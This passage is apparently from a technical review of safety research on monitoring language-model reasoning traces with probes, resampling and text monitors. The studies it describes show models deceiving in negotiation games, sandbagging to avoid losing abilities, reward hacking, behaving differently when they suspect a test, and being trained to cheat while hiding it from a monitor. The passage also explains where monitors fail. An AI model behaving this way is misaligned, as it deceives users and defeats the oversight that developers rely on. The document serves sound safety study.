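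*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) has the most extensive timing data on a harmful choice other than refusal. Merrill and Srivastava put models in five situations where deception is advantageous: a card game with bluffing, a guide paid for each instruction given to someone in a maze, a financial adviser earning commission, a used-car sale, and a job negotiation. The prompts contain no request to deceive. A program that alone has access to all the facts labels the outcome, for example by checking whether the announced cards match the ones played.

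For each starting situation, the researchers sampled until they had an honest and a deceptive trace. They then estimated the probability of deception after selected sentences by sampling 50 continuations from each. They chose the sentences with a search that first found a point where deception became more likely than not, then concentrated on the largest rise, so they tested only 14 or 15 positions per trace. They counted a rise of more than 0.3 at one sentence as a commitment to deceive, and a fall of more than 0.3 as a commitment to honesty. With 50 continuations, 0.3 is about three standard errors, so noise alone would rarely produce a change that large.

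| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump | Average position of first jump | Honest traces with a jump | Average position of first jump | Average sentences per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% | 65 |
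| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% | 44 |

Jumps towards deception came, on average, 57 to 67% of the way through the trace. Based on the average trace length, that leaves very roughly 15 to 30 sentences of reasoning in which a monitor could respond if it caught the jump immediately.

In three of the four models, however, most deceptive traces had no such jump. The probability of deception may have risen in smaller steps or been high from the start. A high starting probability would fit the results for gpt-oss-20b well. Each deceptive trace has an honest partner from the same situation, so both start with the same probability of deception. If that probability is 0.9, the deceptive trace has to gain only 0.1, while the honest one has to lose 0.9. Jumps would then be rare in deceptive traces and common in honest ones, as they were for gpt-oss-20b. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model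 shows the reverse pattern, which would fit a starting probability that was usually low.

People could often recognise the jump in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers 100 excerpts from deceptive traces, ending either just before or just after the sentence with the jump. A majority expected deception in 26% of the excerpts that ended before it and 79% of those that ended after it. Yet a classifier using word frequencies barely beat chance on a situation absent from its training, with an AUROC of at most 0.544. A bluff and a misleading sales pitch use different words, even if a reader understands both. Classifiers using the model's activations and attention patterns did better, and the best combination reached 0.755.

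The labels also include some outcomes that few people would call deception. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a model that misreads the map gets the same label as one that deliberately prolongs the route. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions rather than intentions.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows why a model's later account of when it decided is poor evidence, although asking for one takes far less compute than resampling. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. If a researcher repeats the conversation with identical text and allows random sampling only in the last reply, the answer may be different each time. No run can have settled on its own number earlier,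 because the model's state was the same in all of them until that reply. The answer only makes it look as if the model had already chosen. Likewise, a sentence that raises the probability of deception from 0.4 to 0.9 does more than report a fixed plan, since the model could have written a different sentence and then been honest.

### Reward hacking and sandbagging

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked a signal associated with reward hacking as three small models reasoned. They fine-tuned each model once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking, then trained a probe to distinguish the two versions by their activations. They applied the probe to versions trained on mixtures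 of the two kinds of data and averaged its output over stretches of 64 tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose towards the end. In Falcon3-7B, it rose late when reward hacking made up 5 or 10% of the training data, but was more even at higher shares. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. The abstract's statement that the signal often emerges early therefore describes Llama much better than Qwen.

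These results don't show when the model decided to exploit a flaw. The probe learned to identify which version of the model produced an activation, so every token from the reward-hacking version counted as positive, including any from honest answers. A high value may reflect that version's general style. Finding when the model decided would require resampling and labeling each run.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) addresses a related problem, reward hacking that doesn't appear in the trace. It measures how much reasoning effort a model puts into math and coding tasks, on the principle that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task. The method aims to identify which answers depend on a loophole, not the sentence where the model chose to use it.

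Studies of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also don't measure when the model decides. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a chat model writing out its reasoning, with prompts saying that correct answers would lead to the removal of its arithmetic abilities. In one example, the model correctly added 385 and 898, then wrote that it must choose a wrong option. In 99.3% of the arithmetic cases, the trace stated the intention to fail, and replacing the trace restored the correct answer. The sandbagging therefore depended on the written reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how early in the trace it became likely. On coding tasks, however, the model sometimes wrote that it would fail and then submitted correct code.

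### Recognising a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The clearest evidence of when a model recognises a test comes from Aranguri's *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*. At the end of each sentence in a trace, he calculates the probability that the model would next write "The user might be testing" by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. This way, he doesn't have to wait for the model to write it.

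For the open model Kimi K2.5, this probability, measured before the trace began, distinguished safety-test prompts from ordinary user conversations with an AUROC of 0.74. Among the test prompts alone, it predicted which ones would lead the model to mention a test in at least one of 100 runs, with an AUROC of 0.77. Using the sentence "This is clearly a test" raised both figures to 0.83. The prediction among test prompts is more convincing, because safety tests differ from ordinary conversations in many ways besides being tests.

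The score depended far more on the prompt than on the individual run. Whether a prompt ever led the model to mention a test explained 24.9% of the variance in the score, while whether the individual run mentioned one explained only 0.4%. An early reading can therefore be used to identify prompts that make the model likely to suspect a test, but not to predict which runs will mention one. Similarly, a probe at the end of a prompt can estimate the refusal rate but can't predict whether a given run will end in refusal.

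Reasoning may still add to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary chat versions of three large models on 240 prompts. The reasoning versions recognised tests more often, with gaps of 9.3 to 30.8%. The versions also differ in their training, so the written trace may not explain the whole gap.

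Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, looked for the point in a trace where a model recognizes that it is being tested. They used a model that other researchers had trained to add type hints, optional labels for the kinds of data in a program, when it believes it is being tested. They sampled 50 continuations from each of seven points in two traces. Many continuations from early points mentioned a test when the prompt hinted at one, but when the user's message was neutral, few did until the trace itself had raised the idea. Two traces are too few to establish a typical lead time, and the researchers describe the work as incomplete.

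Their outcome was also whether the model mentioned the test, and that mention may not be what changes its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the traces of similarly trained models until no detectable mention remained. The models still used type hints more often in test-like settings, by 7.0% for the main model and 65.3% for a smaller one. The mention therefore can't cause the whole difference, at least in models trained to behave this way.

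Evidence from models without such training is mixed. Aranguri cites his earlier work with Bloom, in which sentences about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found such statements had only a limited effect on behaviour. None of these studies measures when recognising a test changes what the model will do. Kroiz and colleagues propose measuring this by resampling traces that never mention a test and using the behaviour itself, such as the type hints, as the outcome.

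## Predicting the outcome from activations and from text

Resampling can show when an outcome became likely, but it takes far too many tokens to run on every conversation. A live monitor has to work from one unfinished trace. A text monitor predicts the outcome from the words alone, while a probe predicts it from the model's activations. Probes predicted better than text monitors in two detailed comparisons, one on harmful requests and the other on multiple-choice questions. But their advantage is smaller than the headline figures, and for one large model it is almost zero on questions that require written reasoning.

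The activations add no information to the text, because anyone with the model's weights could recompute them from the prompt and the trace so far. A probe still has an advantage because it uses the results of the processing that determines what the model writes next, while a person or a second language model has to guess how this model tends to continue. When a text monitor fails, the evidence may still be in the trace, but in a form that is hard to use without the model's weights.

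### Labelling unfinished traces

Chan and colleagues tried to predict whether five open reasoning models would comply with harmful requests. Three were s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on only 1,000 science and mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. The requests came from the benchmarks StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

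For each request, the model wrote one trace up to a token limit. The researchers split the trace into sentences, removed them one at a time from the end, and had the model write a new response after each shortened version. The benchmark's evaluator then labelled each response safe or unsafe. A trace of 33 sentences gave 33 labelled examples, and the 313 StrongREJECT requests gave 10,263 examples for s1.1-7B at a limit of 500 tokens.

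The labels come from forced answering, so each one describes what the model did when it had to stop at that sentence. Each label also comes from a single response. If the model would refuse 70% of the time from some prefix, even a perfect monitor would get the label wrong in 30% of cases. The highest achievable score is therefore below 1, but the study doesn't estimate it.

Most traces also seem to have run into the token limit. Their average length almost doubled each time the limit doubled, from 33 sentences at 500 tokens to 64 at 1,000, 126 at 2,000 and 239 at 4,000. Many of the "complete" traces therefore probably stopped at the limit, before the model had written a conclusion, which would make them harder for anyone to interpret.

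The probe uses the last-layer activation at the final token of the latest sentence. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, reduces this activation to 50 numbers. Logistic regression, the same formula as the linear probe described earlier, turns them into a probability that the response will be safe. With only 50 weights and a constant to learn, the probe worked with as few as 50 training examples, while a small neural network trained on the same data identified no safe responses. The researchers tested every monitor on requests that were not in its training data.

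### The probe against its rivals

The text monitors received the request and the trace. They included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and the reasoning model o4-mini. Chan and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a small language model designed for classification, on the same labels as the probe. They tested the benchmarks' own harmfulness evaluators too, applying them to the trace instead of the response and predicting a harmful response whenever they classified the trace as harmful.

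The table gives F1 scores for traces of up to 500 tokens, with safe responses as the positive class. It uses the chance baseline described earlier. The third column, which is not in the paper, gives the approximate score for labeling every response safe. If p is the share of safe responses, the chance baseline scores about p. Labeling every response safe gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so it scores 2p/(1 + p).

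| Model and benchmark | Chance | Calling everything safe | GPT-4.1-nano | Harmfulness evaluator | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongREJECT | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongREJECT | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongREJECT | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
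| Distilled Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, StrongREJECT | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The probe has the highest F1 in every row. The trivial baseline of labeling everything safe would beat GPT-4.1-nano on two of the models. ModernBERT did little better than this baseline on s1.1-7B's StrongREJECT traces, with an F1 of 0.44, but reached 0.65 on HarmBench.

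F1 also depends on the threshold a monitor uses to separate safe from unsafe. The probe learned its threshold from these labels, whereas the harmfulness evaluators kept one suited to a different task. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which avoids this problem by averaging precision over all possible thresholds. On this measure, the probe clearly outperforms the best text classifier on s1.1-7B (0.73 against 0.59 on StrongREJECT), matches it on s1.1-14B and the distilled Qwen model, and does worse on the distilled Llama model (0.54 against 0.61). The paper's claim that the probe significantly outperforms all text-based methods therefore holds for F1 but not for the area under the curve.

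Seven computer science graduate students also took part, judging only 60 examples because reading traces is slow. Some first received 100 labelled examples to learn from, and the rest got only instructions. The group with examples averaged an F1 of 0.52 and the group without them 0.57, both below the score of a probe trained on the same 100 examples. With so few test cases, recognising one more safe response would raise F1 by about 0.04, so the difference between the groups means little. Their accuracies of 76% and 78% are more informative, because labelling every response unsafe would be correct about 73% of the time if the sample had the same mix as the full StrongREJECT data.

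### Contradicting traces

The students said the traces rarely gave a definite sign of what the model would do. Some looked at trace length or searched for words such as "illegal", and found that neither helped consistently. The main difficulty was contradicting traces, whose stated stance is the opposite of what the model does in its final response.

The text of a trace can mislead in both directions. A model may work through a harmful method in its trace and then refuse, so a harmfulness evaluator reading the trace wrongly predicts a harmful response. Or it may write that a request is illegal and then comply, which misleads a reader who expects a refusal to follow the objection. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which compared the harmfulness of traces and responses in seven models, also describes both kinds of mismatch.

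That expectation comes from human writing, where people who explain at length why they mustn't do something usually don't do it. The s1.1 models learned to reason from science and mathematics traces, where a remark about the law would rarely, if ever, have come before a refusal. They may therefore have learned to make such remarks without learning to act on them. The token limit could also cause contradictions. A trace that stops partway through a list of objections, or through a plan the model would have gone on to reject, is weak evidence of what the model would have concluded.

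Chan and colleagues checked whether the traces were hard to read. They looked through thousands of them and found coherent English throughout, and the students did not complain about readability. The paper suggests that the traces misrepresent the model's reasoning, but the readers may instead have been unfamiliar with this model's patterns. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that opening sentences on the same topic led to very different refusal rates in the distilled Llama model. A reader who hadn't seen that data would have no reason to expect different outcomes from those sentences, although the information is in the text.

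Longer traces made the text classifiers slightly worse, while the probe's F1 stayed at about 0.70. In a long trace, a text classifier has to weigh more remarks pointing to each outcome. The probe uses one activation, in which the model has already combined the information it carries forward from the earlier text.

Reading the trace still has a large advantage over reading the answer alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studied misleading hints in open-weight models, found that a monitor that reads only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. The paper puts the share of unacknowledged cases at 11.8% and suggests that monitors may need activations to catch those.

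### Predicting further ahead

In the comparison so far, the response came right after the text the monitor received. To test earlier predictions, Chan and colleagues varied both the number of sentences observed and the number still to come. For example, if the probe predicts after sentence 20 of a 70-sentence trace, 50 are still to come. The label now comes from the response after all 70 sentences.

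They trained probes in two ways. One scheme used a separate probe for each combination of sentences observed and sentences still to come, so a probe tested with 20 observed and 50 to come was also trained on examples with those numbers. The other reused the probe from the main comparison, which was trained only to predict an immediate response. That probe can predict later outcomes accurately only if the outcome at the cut usually stays the same.

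With separate probes on s1.1-7B, F1 was around 0.50 to 0.60 once the probes had seen 30 to 40 sentences, even when 50 more remained. With five sentences or fewer, F1 was 0.35 to 0.40 for distant outcomes, which may be no better than always predicting safe. The reused probe did better than the separate ones, although it was not trained to predict later outcomes. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the early part of the trace largely determines the outcome and that later sentences mostly elaborate on it.

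Another possible explanation for the reused probe's better performance is that it had more training data. Each combination supplies at most one example per request, so no more than 313 before the researchers set some aside for testing. The full collection of shortened traces has 74,926 examples at the 4,000-token limit used here, and the description of the data suggests that the reused probe was trained on all of them.

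Chan and colleagues then measured how F1 changed with the share of the trace given to the reused probe. For s1.1-7B, F1 rose almost linearly from about 0.50 with no trace to between 0.75 and 0.80 with the full trace. The results were similar for limits of 500 and 4,000 tokens. The larger s1.1 models showed a similar rise, while the scores of the DeepSeek distillations levelled off. These results are averages over many traces, so they may hide sudden jumps in individual traces.

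The F1 score of 0.50 with no trace comes entirely from the prompt, like the first-token predictions of Ri and colleagues. If about 27% of the responses were safe here too, calling everything safe would score 0.43. The prompt would then add about 0.07 and the trace another 0.25 to 0.30. So for this model, most of the information the probe used to predict the outcome appeared after the reasoning began. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction takes about half of the trace. Linear interpolation between the scores with no trace and the full trace would put F1 at about 0.63 to 0.65 at that point.

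### What an F1 of 0.55 is worth

Suppose a monitor reads 100 traces, of which 27 will end in a safe response and 73 in a harmful one. It labels 27 traces safe, 15 of them correctly. Its precision and recall for safe responses are both 15/27, so its F1 is 0.56. It misses 12 of the 73 harmful responses and raises false alarms on 12 of the 27 safe ones. It is right on 76 of the 100 traces, compared with 73 for a rule that labels every trace harmful.

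A different monitor could get nearly the same score, an F1 of 0.55, by labeling 42 traces safe and being right about 19 of them. It would miss 23 of the harmful responses, almost twice as many as the first monitor. This difference would matter a great deal to a developer, but F1 does not show it. A monitor with equal precision and recall and an F1 of about 0.74, close to the level at the end of the trace, would miss 7 of the 73 harmful responses and classify 86 of 100 traces correctly.

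A probe scoring 0.50 to 0.60 can help choose which traces deserve a closer, more resource-intensive check, but it is too weak to decide by itself which responses users receive. Chan and colleagues don't report the share of harmful responses caught at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which would show how useful the probe is as an alarm.

The study also tests only harmful requests. A false alarm on one of these does little damage, because the monitor would stop a response that would have been a refusal anyway. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless, and a probe that responds partly to the topic might stop the model from answering a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's question about poisons. The study can't show how often that would happen.

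The choice of models also limits the results. None of the five had safety training on its reasoning, and they had little training in reasoning from a recognised danger to a refusal. They complied with most of the requests. Text monitors might do much better on a model such as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only refusal, and in only one kind of model.

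### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* compares how well probes and text predict a different kind of outcome, the model's final answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, whether or not that answer is correct. It uses two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, supplied 5,280 questions that mostly require recall. GPQA-Diamond supplied 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

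An attention probe, forced answering and a text monitor each made predictions at successive points in the trace. The attention probe uses learned weights to combine the activations of all the tokens so far. On R1's MMLU traces, it averaged 88% accuracy over all positions, whereas the accuracy of a linear probe on single tokens was 32%, barely above the 28% of a probe trained on random labels. Chan and colleagues had some success with single tokens, perhaps because a leaning towards refusal affects many tokens, while the letter of an answer matters at only a few.

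The text monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions were to infer from the reasoning alone which option the model would choose, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In one example, a history question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. The paper calls such text performative, meaning that it reads as deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer.

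On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved together. To compare the two cases, the researchers measured the slope of each method's accuracy along the trace and averaged the difference between the slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% during a trace while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55 and the difference is 0.45. If both rise by 50 points at the same pace, the difference is zero.

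| Model | Probe and monitor, MMLU | Probe and monitor, GPQA | Forced answering and monitor, MMLU | Forced answering and monitor, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is stark for R1, but for gpt-oss-120b the difference on hard questions is still about half that on easy ones, so its reasoning on GPQA is much less clearly tied to the written text. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, and they transferred less well for gpt-oss-120b, averaging 51% accuracy on GPQA compared with 68% for R1. However, forced answering, which needs no training, gives similar results.

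The measure doesn't capture constant gaps, since two methods that stay 30 points apart throughout the trace would also have a difference of zero. Part of the gap also comes from the monitor's instructions, which kept Gemini from solving the questions itself. Otherwise, it could have predicted many of R1's MMLU answers from the prompt alone, since both models often get them right. The gap therefore shows how long it takes for an answer to appear in the trace, but doesn't show that an informed observer would be unable to predict it.

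The results apparently depend on how hard a question is for the model answering it. With smaller models, results on the same easy questions looked more like those on harder ones. Among the Qwen distillations of DeepSeek-R1, average probe accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% with 32 billion. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and text monitor was also smaller for the smaller models, particularly early in the trace.

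### Changes of course and early stopping

Gemini also labelled what the paper calls inflection points, where the model corrects itself, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders an earlier step. On MMLU, R1 produced 0.020 inflection points per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 0.045 in all other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

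According to the abstract, inflection points occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The figures support a weaker claim, since confident traces still had about half as many inflection points per step as other traces. Within a trace, R1's reconsiderations on MMLU were twice as common after a shift in the probe's confidence as elsewhere, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, inflection points tended to come before the shifts. A monitor could treat an inflection point as weak evidence that the model was uncertain, but not as a marker of when its answer changed.

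Some changes are clearly genuine. Asked what a line of Python code would output, R1 at first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2. It corrected the answer once its reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

The attention probes were also well calibrated on R1, so predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. This made it possible to stop the reasoning early and return the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract reports different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, presumably at other thresholds.

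The 3% loss of accuracy suggests that some of the later reasoning affected the answer. When a model nearly always confirms its first choice after reviewing its options, most of the review looks redundant, but it occasionally corrects a mistake, and those corrections could matter most in safety decisions.

### Whether the probe only reads the next few words

A probe that predicts the final answer might only be detecting the option the model is about to name. Just before a model writes an option's name, its activations must reflect that name, whichever option it eventually chooses. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles that a small Qwen model solved by writing out its reasoning as ordinary output. They trained two probes on activations from the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate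 and the other to predict the model's final answer.

The next name could be predicted with 97% accuracy (chance was 23%), but the final answer with only 22% (chance was 19%). Accuracy on the final answer was still at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and reached 86% one token before. On these puzzles, a probe that seemed to detect a decision would mostly have been predicting the next word.

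The MMLU results probably have a different explanation. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU with reasoning enabled and a probe that could use the whole prefix, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the model would name. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the result. However, the puzzles have to be worked out, whereas the model can often recall an MMLU answer before it writes anything. Anyone who trains a probe on a new task would have to repeat the check.

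### When the text is enough

Text monitoring works best when the model can't reach the outcome without writing down the steps, because a competent reader can then follow them in the trace. R1's answers to GPQA questions are the clearest example. Some harmful actions probably also require written steps. A model that plans blackmail has to connect facts from several emails, and in the traces that Macar and colleagues studied, it wrote the plan openly. Crowdworkers could also often tell from the text when a model had turned to deception.

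Refusal resembles the easy questions because it doesn't depend on long written calculation. The trace can still change the outcome on borderline requests, but its text may influence the model in ways a reader would not recognise.

The boundary also moves as models improve. A model may have to work through a problem in writing that its successor can solve without writing anything, and the trace is then no longer a reliable record of the reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and that its traces reveal less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

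OpenAI measured this by having a second model, the monitor, read the traces and answer questions about what Astra had done. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when the traces were longer. It remained in two test settings because a change the testers had made to the task influenced Astra's answers, while Astra gave an unrelated reason in its trace.

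OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the findings as largely based on tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. But the shorter, less informative traces also appeared in tests without such instructions. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitoring activations. Outside researchers can't check whether a probe would make up for the loss, because Astra's weights aren't public.

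### Training a model to write more informative traces

Developers might also be able to reverse the decline through training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for traces that make its response more predictable. For each prompt x, the model writes several traces, each followed by a response. The reward for a trace t and its response y is

r = [ln P(y | x, t) − ln (average of P(y | x, t′) over the sampled traces t′)] / (length of y)

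Suppose the model writes two traces for a prompt, and a particular refusal has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the first trace's score for that refusal is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 before dividing by length. If the refusal has probability 0.5 after both traces, both score 0, because reading them doesn't help predict whether the model will give that refusal.

A model could exploit this reward by developing a private code that links its traces to its responses. To discourage this, the training penalises changes in how the model responds to a given trace. It also concentrates on the least informative traces and uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

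Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor, which read only the trace, caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the new training left out the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms reached 20.1%. On models that had not been trained to hide cheating, both probes and text monitors predicted unsafe behaviour better after the new training on three benchmarks.

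These gains may come from the model starting to describe what it was already doing, or from it shifting to different behaviour that it describes more plainly in its traces. In the coding test, the share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, so the behaviour changed. The remaining cheating may also have been of a kind that was easier to detect.

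## Following the signal through the trace

A probe can produce a score after every token, so a live monitor has to turn hundreds of scores into one prediction. Using only the latest score is simplest but unreliable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues found that single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

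Changes in q, the outcome probability, can explain very little of this movement. Over a whole run, the expected squared changes in q sum to at most 0.25. The median trace in the safety experiments had 592 tokens, and 591 steps averaging 0.26 have squares that sum to at least 40, which is 160 times that limit. The rest of the movement probably comes from the tokens themselves, since a comma and the word "poison" produce very different activations whatever the model goes on to do.

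### From activations to a curve

Chrabąszcz and colleagues built a system that combines evidence from many tokens and layers. They tested it on seven open models: the distilled Llama model, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two of Google's Gemma-4 models with 12 and 31 billion. The system works in four steps.

1. At 12 to 14 layers of the model, a small neural network φ converts each token's activation h into 256 numbers, or features.
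2. For each feature, the system keeps the highest value reached so far, called the cumulative maximum.
3. A linear formula turns these maxima into one score per layer.
4. A second set of learned weights combines the layer scores into a probability.

For one layer, after token t, this reads

uₜ = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ)) and sₜ = w · uₜ + b

where the maximum applies to each feature separately. The combined probability is

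pₜ = σ(α₁ × (score of layer 1) + α₂ × (score of layer 2) + … + c)

The values p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on form a curve along the prompt and the trace. The last value alone is the static prediction.

Learning the layer weights removes the need to search for the best layer. For Qwen3-8B, training the combined probe took 1.6 GPU-hours, while training a separate probe at each of 36 layers took 44.8. The combined probe has 46 to 86 million parameters, whereas the probe that Chan and colleagues used had 51 parameters. Much of that size seems unnecessary, since replacing the neural networks with linear formulas lowered AUROC by only about one point.

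A running maximum never decreases, but the curve can still fall because some features have negative weights. Suppose feature A accompanies harmful content, feature B accompanies refusal, and the score is σ(A − B − 1). The table applies this formula to five tokens in three ways.

| Token | A | B | Latest token | Average so far | Maximum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
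| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At the fifth token, the highest A so far is 4 and the highest B is 3, so the last column is σ(4 − 3 − 1) = 0.50. The latest-token score changes by 0.65 per token on average, the average score by 0.20 and the maximum score by 0.23. The maximum score falls only when B reaches a new high. A long harmless passage would leave it unchanged, because the highest A so far would still be 4.

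Pooling makes the curve steadier partly by making it less responsive to new tokens. In an average over 500 tokens, the newest token has 1/500 of the weight. A maximum changes only when a token's value exceeds all earlier ones, and if the values came in random order, the 500th token would have a 1 in 500 chance of doing so. But an unusually strong signal late in a long trace raises the maximum immediately, while the average dilutes it. This difference would matter if the outcome changed near the end of the trace.

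### Reading the shape of the curve

The researchers then computed 55 features of each curve and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the outcome from them. For the last column of the table, such features would include:

- **Level:** the mean is 0.74 and the final value is 0.50.
- **Trend:** the best-fitting straight line is almost flat, at −0.007 per token, although the curve drops 0.45 from its peak.
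- **Volatility:** the variance is 0.04, and the curve crosses its own mean twice.
- **Time above a threshold:** three of the five values, or 60%, exceed 0.7.

The most useful features for harmful responses described where the curve ended, such as its final value and the ratio of that value to the peak. Volatility mattered more for math errors. The exact choice of features seems unimportant, since a standard public set of time-series features did about as well.

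### What pooling adds

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the three ways of reading a probe on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each model's responses as harmful or not. The probes could use the prompt and the trace but not the response.

The researchers also varied the training data. The option that took the least work was a template, which puts a labelled conversation from a safety dataset between fixed phrases and ends with "The above content is". It requires no traces from the model. The option that took the most work was to generate the model's own traces and label what it did afterwards. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. Each row averages the published results for seven models.

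| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response in a template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Response alone in a template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Dataset messages without a template | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own traces | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| All four | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Average and max pooling both beat reading only the last token in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The difference between the two is much smaller, with max pooling ahead by about one point overall and in only 18 of the 28 combinations. Even that lead may not come from pooling at all, because the max probe uses a more complex classifier than the average and last-token probes.

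An earlier version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which covered four models, reported that average pooling did little better than guessing. The cause was a rounding error. The average probe compares two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, but the number format used in the evaluation could represent only multiples of 8 or 16 at that size, so rounding erased the difference that decided each prediction. With more precise arithmetic, average pooling almost matched max pooling.

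Chrabąszcz and colleagues also conclude that templates work nearly as well as a model's own traces. With maximum pooling, this holds for the Llama and Qwen models, which averaged 95.4 with templates and 96.5 with their own traces. But the Gemma models fell from 96.3 and 93.4 with their own traces to 86.2 and 81.7 with templates. This drop did not occur with average pooling.

Much of the high AUROC comes from the prompt. The curve classifier averaged 90.6 using only the first 5% of the trace, or about 30 tokens at the median length, and 94.4 using the full trace. Because the data mix harmful and harmless requests, recognising the type of request is enough to predict many outcomes. Text monitors averaged 77 to 82, but they received the trace without the prompt, which limits the comparison.

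### Where the curve helps

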